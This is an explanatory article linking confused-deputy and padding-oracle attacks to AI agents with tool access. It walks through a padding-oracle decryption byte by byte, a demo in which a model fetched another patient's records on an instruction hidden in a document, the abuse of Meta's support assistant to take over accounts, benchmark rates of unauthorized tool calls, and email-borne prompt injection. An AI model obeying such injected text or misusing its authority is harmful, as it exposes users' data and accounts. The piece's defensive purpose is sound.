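# Language models as confused deputies and decryption oracles

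## What are a confused deputy and a decryption oracle?

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A decryption oracle is a component whose answers to chosen queries reveal the content of encrypted data to someone without the key. Both ideas come from computer security. Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and attacks published in 1998 and 2002 made decryption oracles a practical concern. They matter again because companies now put language models that process text from almost anybody into systems that hold private data, keys and permissions.

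### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers train it on very large amounts of text and then train it further to follow instructions, so that it usually continues a question with an answer. On its own, the model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or send a message.

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as email, a database or a browser. The operator, who builds the application, describes the tools in the model's input. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request with concrete arguments, such as "fetch order 4017" or "send this text to that address". The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. The software usually does this with credentials that the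 operator or the user has given to the application as a whole, so the model chooses how to use authority that the software holds. The model's input is a single stream of text that can include the operator's instructions, the user's question, a web page and an email from a stranger.

A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority an action takes place. In an email assistant, the user is a principal but the sender of an incoming message is not, even though the model receives both people's words in the same way. Outside text is text written by someone other than the model's user or operator. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction, which can happen because models cannot reliably tell data from instructions. If a sender with no access to the mailbox emails a request for copies of other messages and the assistant forwards them, the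 sender has used the assistant's access, a kind of failure that dates back about half a century.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a story he called nearly true, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which programming language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory.

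The same directory held BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned its name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested that the file be opened for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

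Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reason to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and somebody with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse BILL in particular, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever someone added another. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its license, though no line of the code had changed.

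The obvious next step, narrowing the compiler's permission, would limit the damage but not solve the problem. If the compiler could write only to STAT, the one file it needed to write in SYSX, BILL would be safe. But a customer could still name STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the operating system would let the compiler overwrite the statistics. Hardy notes in a parenthesis that STAT needs protection too, as a warning to anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities. A customer can exploit any access the compiler needs. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) shows this more clearly with a simplified version of the story, in which the compiler itself keeps the billing records and so must be able to write to BILL. The compiler's access is legitimate, but it uses that access for the wrong purpose.

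Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's before opening a file. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. The rules were already getting too complicated. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

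### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

One can draw the permissions at Tymshare as a table, with a row for each party and a column for each file.

| | Customer's own file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, run by that customer | write | write | write |

An access control list is one column of such a table, stored with the file, and it records who may do what to that file. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds references to the things it may use. Miller and colleagues argued that the two designs are not equivalent. Many people had thought they were because the table is the same for both, but the table leaves out how a program refers to a file. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name, which anyone can write down, and the system separately looks up whether that program has permission. The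 operating system combined the name BILL, which the customer supplied, with the compiler's permission to write to that file, without recording that they came from different sources.

This kind of permission is called ambient authority. It applies to whatever a program does, without the program indicating which permission it is using or for whom. Miller and colleagues compared it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone on its list. On Unix systems, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

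A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. (The term does not refer here to a model's skill.) Under this design, Tymshare's compiler would have held a capability for STAT from the start, and each customer would have supplied a capability for the output file with the request to compile. The compiler would write statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. A customer without a capability for BILL could not get the compiler to write there by typing the file's name, because the compiler would never use names. The compiler also would not need to judge whether a request looks suspicious.

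Hardy reported that capabilities were less of a burden than he had feared. They replaced so many other mechanisms that systems based on them were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists. He had a professional interest in capabilities, since he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. Most computers still use ambient authority.

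A program that tries each of its capabilities in turn until one works loses their protection against confused deputy attacks, as Miller and colleagues pointed out, because it no longer chooses which authority to use. Even when a program uses the right capability, some attacks remain possible. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves in a small formal language that capabilities cannot prevent every attack of this kind. In one counterexample, a privileged program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place only the program can write to. The program uses the right capability on the right target, and the attacker chooses only the content, much as a website visitor can slip database commands into a form that the web server passes along. In another, the attacker controls a single yes-or-no value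 that determines which of two numbers the program writes.

Rajani and colleagues showed that tracking provenance does stop these attacks. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks a value with a low label from being stored in a place that requires a high one. To catch every case, it must also track influence through the program's branches, as in the yes-or-no example, which adds considerably more run-time overhead than tracking copies alone. The result is discouraging for protecting language models with capabilities alone, because outside text can influence the content of a tool call even when its target is correct.

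### A formal definition, and the clause it needs

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem in four conditions. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and let Priv(X) be the set of privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
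2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy holds it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

With "write" for o and BILL for r, the four conditions describe Hardy's story. But they also describe an ordinary visit to the bank, where nobody does anything wrong. A customer may not open the cash drawer or alter the ledger, but the teller may, and does both because the customer hands over a withdrawal slip. Banks employ tellers because customers lack these privileges, and many useful programs exist for the same reason. For example, a shop's AI assistant that looks up a customer's order in a table the customer cannot read meets the four conditions every time it works as intended.

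So the definition also needs a policy clause saying that the user lacks the right to cause the operation. Gallo adds this later in the same paper under the name "authority to cause". Each request carries the set of things the requester may cause, which can include things the requester may not do directly. Gallo's example is a payment gateway that moves money because the user was entitled to make the payment, even though the user holds no banking authority. Under this clause, a bank slip for the customer's own account is legitimate but one with someone else's account number is not, even though the teller handles both the same way. The clause doesn't apply to the compiler's statistics, because the compiler writes them on its own account and not at a customer's request.

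Rajani and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, had met the same difficulty in a different form. Their basic test counts a program as safe if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot affect the value that ends up there or the attacker could have written that value without help. A working compiler fails this test because customers affect their own bills, since a longer source file can cost more to compile. Their remedy, "endorsement", lets the programmer mark the billing step as one in which the program deliberately acts for the customer, and the definition then skips that step. This is rather blunt, because a marked step is exempt from the test whether or not it computes the bill correctly.

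Gallo's clause is more fine-grained, but it works only if somebody has written down what each requester may cause. That list is short for a compiler but may not exist for an agent. A user who asks an assistant to "sort out the invoices from last month" has not specified which files it may open or whom it may write to, and the operator could hardly have listed these in advance. As Gallo observes, the file name in Hardy's story has a clear counterpart in such systems, namely a tool-call parameter, such as a document or customer number, that the requester can influence and that the agent looks up under authority from somewhere else.

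### Oracles in cryptography

Hardy's customer destroyed a file, whereas the attacks on encryption described next extract information without altering anything. *STACCO* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes an oracle attack as one in which the adversary queries a vulnerable system, adapts each query to the earlier responses, and uses those responses to break the encryption. The response can be a message, but it can also be a side channel, which is anything observable that varies with secret data. *Revisiting and Evaluating Software Side-channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in Cryptographic Applications* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2019) lists three side channels that an attacker can observe across a network: the content of a reply, its size and the time it takes.

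Cryptographers had long known that some ciphers fail if the attacker can submit ciphertexts and receive their decryptions. Many regarded this as a theoretical weakness because they assumed nobody would offer such a service. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed that an attacker needs only one bit of information per query, and that real servers were revealing it.

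His target was RSA as used in SSL 3.0, a forerunner of the TLS protocol that protects web traffic today. RSA encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a private key. The message is a large number m, and its ciphertext is c = m^e mod n, where n and e are public. Before encryption, the sender puts the message in a standard format: the bytes 00 and 02, at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and then the data. A server that decrypted a block and found the wrong format returned an error.

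Anyone can multiply an RSA-encrypted message m by a number s, without knowing m, by multiplying the ciphertext by s^e. The attacker records a ciphertext, sends the server altered versions for many values of s, and notes which ones the server accepts. If the server accepts a version, m·s mod n begins with the bytes 00 02. In Bleichenbacher's notation, it lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes. Each acceptance therefore rules out a range of values for m. Once a single range is left, each further acceptance cuts it roughly in half, until one number remains.

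Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about 2^20 (roughly a million) queries for a 1,024-bit key. In tests against his own version of the oracle, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. The cryptographer Hal Finney examined three SSL servers for him. One checked only the format. Another checked more but returned different alerts for different faults, which still permitted the attack. The third checked everything and revealed nothing that an attacker could use.

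The later standard TLS 1.2 closes the gap by having the server prepare a random value beforehand. If the format is wrong, the server continues with that value as though decryption had succeeded. TLS 1.3 removed this use of RSA altogether, which *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) says "finally closes the door (hopefully)".

### A padding oracle, worked through on one block

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) extended the idea to symmetric ciphers, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. The attack needs a padding oracle, a decryption oracle that reveals only whether a decrypted message is correctly formatted.

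A block cipher encrypts a fixed number of bytes at a time, which is 16 for the common cipher AES. Messages rarely fill their last block exactly, so the sender pads them. One missing byte is filled with 01, two with 02 02, three with 03 03 03, and so on, up to a full block of padding. In CBC mode, the sender also combines each block with the ciphertext of the block before it using XOR. This operation, written ⊕, compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. XORing with the same byte twice restores the original, so a ⊕ b ⊕ b = a.

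Let C be the ciphertext block under attack, C′ the ciphertext block before it, and X the result of running C through the cipher in reverse with the secret key. The receiver recovers the plaintext P as

P = X ⊕ C′.

The attacker has seen C and C′ and needs only X to compute P. To find X, the attacker replaces C′ with a block R they choose and sends R followed by C. The receiver computes X ⊕ R and checks whether the result ends in valid padding. The attacker cannot see the result but learns whether the padding was valid.

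As the last byte of R runs through its 256 possible values, so does the last byte of X ⊕ R, and at one of them it equals 01, which is valid padding. For example, if the receiver accepts when the last byte of R is 3C (in hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte), then the last byte of X is 3C ⊕ 01 = 3D. If the last byte of the genuine C′ was 58, the last byte of the plaintext is 3D ⊕ 58 = 65, the code for the letter "e". Occasionally the receiver accepts for another reason, for instance because the result ends in 02 02. A few extra queries, which the usual count leaves out, settle such cases.

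The attacker finds the second-to-last byte of X the same way, using two bytes of padding. They already know the last byte of X, so they can set the last byte of R to make the result end in 02, then vary the byte before it until the receiver accepts 02 02. They repeat this with 03 03 03 for the next byte, and so on to the front of the block.

Each byte takes at most 256 queries, so a 16-byte block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096. On average the right value turns up halfway through, which gives 2,048. Vaudenay's general formula for this average is bW/2, for a block of b bytes with W possible values each. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 256^16 possibilities, a number with 39 digits. The oracle lets the attacker confirm one byte at a time without ever learning the key, so the work for each byte is added instead of multiplied.

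In 2002, this attack was more practical against some protocols than others. In TLS 1.0, a padding error ended the session, so after one wrong guess the attacker faced a new key. WTLS, the variant for mobile phones of the time, sent padding errors as unencrypted warnings and normally let the session continue, which made it a nearly perfect oracle. TLS 1.0 encrypted its error codes, but *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), a note from the developers of the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, warned that an attacker could get the same information from an error log.

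### From hidden errors to authenticated encryption

Returning the same error for every fault helps, but the server's timing can still reveal which fault occurred. In TLS, the sender computed an integrity code over the message, added padding, and then encrypted the result, so the receiver had to process the padding before the code. A server that stopped at bad padding did not check the code and so replied sooner. In February 2003, the OpenSSL project published an advisory about attacks that measured this delay. In *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Ramzan (2003) recommended care with the timing of replies as well as with error handling. Bleichenbacher had already described a similar leak in 1998, for servers that check a signature only if the format is right.

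Developers went on to hide the timing too, and by 2017, according to Xiao and colleagues, almost all widely used implementations withstood oracle attacks over the network. Xiao and colleagues then tried a different position. They ran the encryption libraries inside SGX enclaves, a feature of Intel processors that shields a program from the rest of its own machine, and took the role of a hostile operating system that watches which parts of the program run. All five libraries they examined leaked enough to serve as an oracle. Against OpenSSL, they recovered a secret under a 4,096-bit RSA key with 57,286 queries. They reported the flaws to Intel and to the makers of the three libraries they had attacked. An attacker on the network does not have this view, so the result did not make the older network attacks possible again. It does show that concealment is a weak defense, because the server still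 computes the telling bit and each new way of observing the server may expose it.

Authenticated encryption is a better fix because it makes the bit useless to the attacker. Each ciphertext carries a tag, which is a short value that only a holder of the secret key can compute. The receiver checks the tag before doing anything that depends on the content, and discards the message if the tag is wrong. In the worked example, the attacker can still send R followed by C but cannot compute a matching tag. The receiver therefore rejects all 256 variants before checking the padding, and the attacker learns only that the messages were not genuine, which they already knew.

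Vaudenay proposed this order of checks in 2002. He had first considered authentication excessive and preferred to encrypt a simple checksum with the message, but the cryptographer David Wagner showed him an attack on that scheme too. He put the proposal under the heading "A Fix which May Work" because he had no proof for it. The approach has since become standard. McGrew (2008), in *Authenticated Encryption*, defined a common interface for authenticated ciphers on the internet, and TLS 1.3 permits no other kind.

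The interface takes four inputs: a secret key, a plaintext, a nonce (a value that must not repeat under the same key) and associated data. McGrew specifies that associated data are authenticated but not encrypted. They deal with genuine ciphertexts that have been put in the wrong place, which the tag alone can't detect. Suppose a clinic encrypts each patient's notes under one key. Somebody with access to the storage but not to the key copies the ciphertext of Alice's notes into Bob's record, then Bob asks to see his file. Nobody has altered the ciphertext, so the tag is valid, and the clinic's software decrypts Alice's notes for Bob.

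If the clinic had supplied the patient's number as associated data when it encrypted the notes, decryption would fail here, because the software would supply Bob's number and the tag would not match. The documentation of *package mirage-crypto*, an OCaml encryption library, describes associated data as a way to prevent the use of the same ciphertext "at a different location". It protects only the details the designer includes. If the designer included the patient's number but no date, an old version of Alice's notes could still replace a newer one. Context binding means making ciphertext valid only for the user, conversation and model it was made for. It becomes important with encrypted reasoning blocks, which contain a model's hidden reasoning, encrypted by the provider and held by the customer between requests.

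### What the two ideas share

The clinic's software is both a decryption oracle for Bob and a confused deputy. Bob lacks the privilege to decrypt Alice's notes, the software has it, and Bob's request causes the software to use it. The padding oracle meets the same four conditions, although the one about policy needs some care. Anyone may send a web server an encrypted message, and the server must decrypt the message to handle it. A stranger may therefore cause the server to decrypt a message but may not learn the result, and the server reveals a little about the result with each error.

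In both cases, a component with legitimate access answers a request from someone who is not entitled to the answer. No one steals a key or breaks a cipher, and the designers intended each individual step. The remedies are also similar. A capability ties the permission to the reference, and associated data tie the ciphertext to its place, so neither the compiler nor the server has to detect a bad request.

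A language model with access to a mailbox or a database is in the same position as the compiler and the server, but two differences favour the attacker. Anyone whose text reaches the model can make requests of it in ordinary language. The model also replies in whole sentences, whereas Bleichenbacher's attack got only one bit from each of the server's replies.

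## What goes wrong when a model acts with the system's permissions instead of the user's?

An employee without access to the HR database asks the company's AI assistant for everyone's salaries. The assistant has access because it also performs administrative tasks there. If it runs the query and prints the result, the employee has in effect read the database. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give this as their example of a confused deputy in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. It can happen without a hidden instruction, and the employee may not know that they lack permission to see the salaries.

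Siu and colleagues draw permissions as a graph. Its points are users, files, databases and the agent itself, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second. They write R for the set of arrows. In the salary case,

(employee, HR database) ∉ R, but (agent, HR database) ∈ R.

The employee doesn't have permission to access the database, but the agent does. If the database checks only which program is connecting, it will answer the query the agent sends on the employee's behalf.

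The company has authenticated the employee, which means it has established who they are. But the employee lacks authorization, which is permission to do a particular thing. Siu and colleagues class the salary query as a breach of "source authorization", yet their formula for that property accepts any instruction from an authenticated source, including the employee. Their formula for "data isolation" does exclude the query, because it lets information flow only along arrows and there is no arrow from the employee to the database. However, it would also exclude the shop's assistant that looks up a customer's own order, so the framework still needs something like Gallo's "authority to cause".

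Since an agent usually connects with the application's own credentials, the database can't distinguish one user's queries from another's. If the software connected as the employee instead, the HR database would refuse the salary query without relying on the model. Siu and colleagues likewise think the agent should act with the user's permissions. This works well inside a company whose employees already have accounts with sensible permissions. But a shop's customers and a clinic's patients usually have no database accounts, so the software between them and the database has to decide what each of them may see.

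The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show where decisions about access belong. A patient logs in and chats with a model, Claude 3 Haiku, which can call a tool to fetch medical histories. The model supplied a patient number and the tool returned the matching record without checking who was logged in, so a patient who asked for someone else's history got it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, telling the model that it could access only the logged-in patient's records. The model then refused the same request, but it complied when the instruction to fetch another patient's history came inside a document.

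The repair that worked was a change to the tool. In one version, the tool compares the patient number with the identity stored in the login session and refuses if they differ. In a shorter version, the tool takes no patient number and fetches the record of the person identified in the session, whatever the model has written. With the repaired tool, the attack failed even under the original, weaker system prompt. Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024 and Quarkslab gave no count of attempts, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how often the attack would work on a current model, but the repair does not depend on that rate. The version without a patient number also resembles a capability, because the patient cannot name another person's record.

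### Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts because a similar comparison was missing. Meta had previewed an AI support assistant in December 2025 and announced its launch on Facebook and Instagram in March, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords, change profile and privacy settings, and report scams. Instagram would get these actions later. But Meta had already begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Quarkslab's repaired tool reads the user's identity from the login session, but the software cannot do this for people who have no session.

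Attackers used the assistant to obtain password reset links for other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly showed pro-Iranian images. The attackers also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the retailer Sephora was another victim, and hackers reportedly sold many high-profile accounts on the dark web.

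Meta told the attorney general of Nebraska in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June, that an intruder could have reached the account owner's direct messages, contact details, date of birth, posts, activity history and linked services. Meta did not know what, if anything, the intruders had read. They could log in only where the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Attackers also requested resets for accounts with that protection but could not get into them, according to a correction in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

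The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. Word of the flaw may have spread before the breach, since Engadget cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. The figure of 20,225 is better read as a maximum, although the newsletter *this week in security* wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. Meta explained in the Nebraska letter that it had counted users whose password someone reset through the tool, who had no second factor and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some of those people may have reset their own passwords and logged in as usual.

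Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled all the reset links that the faulty route had produced. It also required the owners of affected accounts to pass a security check before logging in. On 1 June, its spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the issue "has been resolved". The route was closed, but four days later Meta still listed the underlying repair as work to do before it relaunched the tool. The repaired system would compare the email address with the account's existing information before starting any reset. Meta was also reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

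### A confused model or a missing check?

Meta attributed the fault to code outside the model. It wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in "a separate code path" meant the system did not verify that the email address in a request belonged to the account. The system therefore sent the reset link to whatever address the requester had given.

Several commentators blamed the model, or the decision to rely on one. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the case a prompt injection and cites another site that called it a textbook confused deputy. In *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many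 others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, and blamed the decision to let a support bot carry out an entire account recovery.

Willison is right about the term, because the attackers typed into a support chat, where the model is supposed to treat messages as requests, not data. "Confused deputy" fits better, since the attackers had no right to reset these passwords but their requests caused the support system to use its power to do so. The term fits whether or not anything misled the model. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file even though it had no judgement to mislead.

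On Meta's account of the bug, the missing check was enough to cause the takeovers, and a working one would have stopped them. If Meta had replaced the chatbot with an ordinary web form that had the same bug, anyone could have typed in an account name and their own email address, and the system would have sent them the link. If Meta had kept the chatbot but the check had worked, the software would have refused to send a link to an unknown address, even if an attacker had convinced the model to send one.

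That account comes only from Meta, which is expanding its use of AI and so has some reason to prefer an ordinary bug as the explanation. The letter contains no transcripts and does not describe the model's instructions or which steps it was free to choose. Still, Meta admitted to an unflattering failure in basic account security, and its planned repair matches the explanation. The public record therefore supports the missing identity check as the direct cause, but it does not show whether the model also ignored instructions that should have made it refuse.

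"Functioned as intended" may understate the flaws in the design, though. The system let the model, or the person chatting with it, supply an email address, so it had to check that address against the account's. A reset tool that took only the account name and looked up the address itself would not need this check. A reader suggested much the same thing in a comment under Schneier's post.

Schneier's doubt carries more weight for people who have lost access to their old email address. They cannot use a link sent there, so somebody has to weigh other evidence that the account is theirs. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, Meta had given the assistant tasks that included relinking a lost email address and verifying ownership. If a model makes that judgement, an attacker can take the account by persuading the model. The threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs that chatbots,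 much like human support staff, can be persuaded and tricked. A fixed comparison cannot settle such a case, but the software can still require a second factor or a waiting period before any change takes effect.

### Showing a model a tool and authorizing a call

Meta's missing comparison is an example of per-call authorization, a check outside the model of whether this principal may make this tool call with these arguments. When operators build an application, they also decide which tools the model can see, and they can easily mistake that control for per-call authorization. A support agent might get a tool for refunds but none for deleting accounts. This usefully prevents the agent from deleting an account, however badly it behaves, but it doesn't control who gets a particular refund or how much they get.

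Agent software usually also checks a tool call against a schema, which describes the fields the tool expects. The schema for a refund might require a number for the amount and an account identifier for the destination. The check would reject a call with a word as the amount, but it would accept a thief's account identifier, which has the same form as a customer's. If the software checks only the tool's name and the form of its arguments, it pays the refund solely because the model requested it.

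Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether popular software for building agents goes further. (His "capability gates" are lists of visible tools, and have little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense.) The June 2026 audit covered two general frameworks for connecting models to tools and data, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code at fixed versions, so that others can check the same lines. He looked for a default check that runs after the model has produced a tool call and before the call takes effect. The check should compare the actual argument values with a policy, and refuse the call if the comparison fails or cannot run.

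None of the three did this by default, though all of them let the operator choose which tools to expose. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool named in the model's output, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks to observe this, but cannot rely on them to block a call. They can also set up a requirement that a person approve calls. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model and records no security event.

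Stripe's toolkit has two broader limits: a fixed list of permitted actions and an access key that the operator can restrict. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, currency, customer and other details that the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may perform further checks, which Mellafe Zuvic did not audit.

He also tested the gap in running code, using a mock merchant system rather than a live service. He gave LangChain a fixed model output that told it to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Mellafe Zuvic presents the gaps as defaults that the developers could harden, not as vulnerabilities in the usual sense. He reports no fix from any of the three projects.

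Whether the frameworks are to blame is debatable. LangChain's developers cannot know which suppliers a company pays or which refunds it allows. An operator can also put the check inside the tool, as Quarkslab did, so that the framework's default does little harm. Mellafe Zuvic accepts this, and counts an application as a confused deputy only if its builder exposes tools that change something and relies on the default. A framework could still refuse every call to such tools until the operator has written a policy. The audit covers source code, not deployed applications, so it doesn't show how many operators have left the check out.

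The gap matters because hostile text often leads models to attempt unauthorized calls. In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic exposed 27 models to such text in a sandbox and counted these attempts. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind an operator might choose for heavy traffic, attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of cases on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted the call every time, to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. The comparison between the two groups has no confidence interval, and the figures count attempts, not successful thefts. Even so, they suggest that an operator who chooses a cheaper model has more need of a check on its calls.

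### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each proposed call against a policy the operator wrote, then allows or denies the call without using a language model. Suppose a shop's policy permits its agent to issue refunds of up to 200 dollars to either of two accounts. The policy also requires an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. ScopeGate would check a proposed refund in five stages.

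| Stage | Condition for passing | Example of a call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | A call to a tool that changes the shop's bank details |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument has a permitted value | A refund to a third account |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number between zero and the limit | A refund of 5,000 dollars |
| Idempotency | The surrounding software has supplied a key, if the tool needs one | A refund without a key |
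| Default deny | The call has passed every check without an error | A call whose arguments make the checking code fail |

Mellafe Zuvic found that the frameworks lacked the second stage. An early version of ScopeGate got the third stage wrong, even though it looks trivial. Many programming languages have a special value called NaN, for "not a number", and evaluate "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with it as false. A program that refuses amounts greater than 200 will therefore let NaN through. ScopeGate's own tests exposed the error, and Mellafe Zuvic fixed it by requiring an amount to be finite and within the range. The last stage exists for similar reasons, since attackers would have a reason to crash the gate's code if a crash opened the gate.

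In the mock merchant system, ScopeGate denied the same change of payout account that LangChain had carried out, and the tool never ran. It also denied all 48 prepared calls meant to get past it, which included disguised spellings, values of the wrong type and missing keys. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed calls and two harmless ones, and ScopeGate allowed only the last two. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials of a payment scenario, and ScopeGate denied every attempt.

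These results are not very surprising, because a program that checks accounts against a list of permitted ones will reject any that are not on it. The tests are more useful for finding coding errors like the one with NaN, though Mellafe Zuvic notes that they do not prove there are no others. There is less evidence on how often the gate refuses legitimate calls. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten harmless calls, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls would still pass such a test about one time in eighteen. The scenarios were also simple, in that the operator could list every permitted account in advance.

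ScopeGate also leaves some of the harder decisions to whoever writes the policy. In the procedure that Mellafe Zuvic published, each tool has its own lists of permitted values, and the procedure does not check who is asking. If a clinic listed all its patients' numbers as permitted values, any patient could still read any other patient's record. The clinic would need a separate policy for each patient's conversation. ScopeGate also checks each argument separately against its own list, which would not have been enough for Meta, because Meta needed to check that a particular email address belonged to a particular account. A list of valid addresses would have included those of all Instagram users, and so possibly an attacker's own.

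The stages also leave gaps. The money ceiling applies to each call, so an operator who wants to limit the day's total needs another rule. The idempotency stage checks only that a key is present and relies on the payment service to recognize repeats. Arguments without a list of permitted values pass unchecked, and nobody could write such a list for the body of an email. ScopeGate can therefore restrict who receives a message but not what it contains. Restricting the contents requires a design that tracks where data came from. As Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges, ScopeGate also does not check the text a model shows directly to the user, so it would not stop an assistant from reciting salaries it had already read.

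This arrangement works only if the model cannot influence the policy. If the model could add accounts to the permitted list, an attacker could trick it into adding an account and then paying it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or long before the conversation begins. A company that had a model compile its list of approved suppliers from old emails would break this rule, and a forged invoice among those emails could put a false supplier on the list.

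## How does outside text make an assistant disclose its user's data?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes this attack and notes that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and work on any assistant that reads it.

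Unlike the employee who asked for everyone's salaries, this user is entitled to all the data, so a check of whether the user may see it would pass. Quarkslab's repaired tool would fetch a logged-in patient's own history even if a stranger's document had prompted the call. The check missing from Meta's support system would also pass, because the account's owner is logged in.

Gallo's definition still fits if we replace the user with the sender of the email, because nobody authorized the sender to cause the forwarding. But the tool call reaches the mail server under the user's name, with no record that the sender's text led to it.

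### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, named after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website lets visitors search for a name. A carelessly written program pastes the visitor's text into an SQL query and sends the whole string to the database. If the visitor typed SQL instead of a name, the database may run it as part of the query.

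The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure from this. The program sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database only compares that text with the stored names and never interprets it as SQL, whatever it contains.

A language model has no such blank. Its input is one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and it computes the next token from the whole sequence. Providers mark where each party's text begins and ends, and train models to give the operator and the user priority. But the model processes these marks along with everything else, and training only makes it tend to follow that priority. A sentence in the email can therefore influence a tool call in the same way as a sentence from the user.

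A strict separation would also make assistants much less useful. People ask them to follow the installation steps on a web page or deal with the requests in a colleague's email, and in those cases the text is supposed to direct what the assistant does. Whether a sentence in a document counts as an instruction depends on what the user wanted. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to distinguish agents from older confused deputies, since with an agent it is unclear what the principal intended, whereas in the older cases it was unclear which principal the program was serving.

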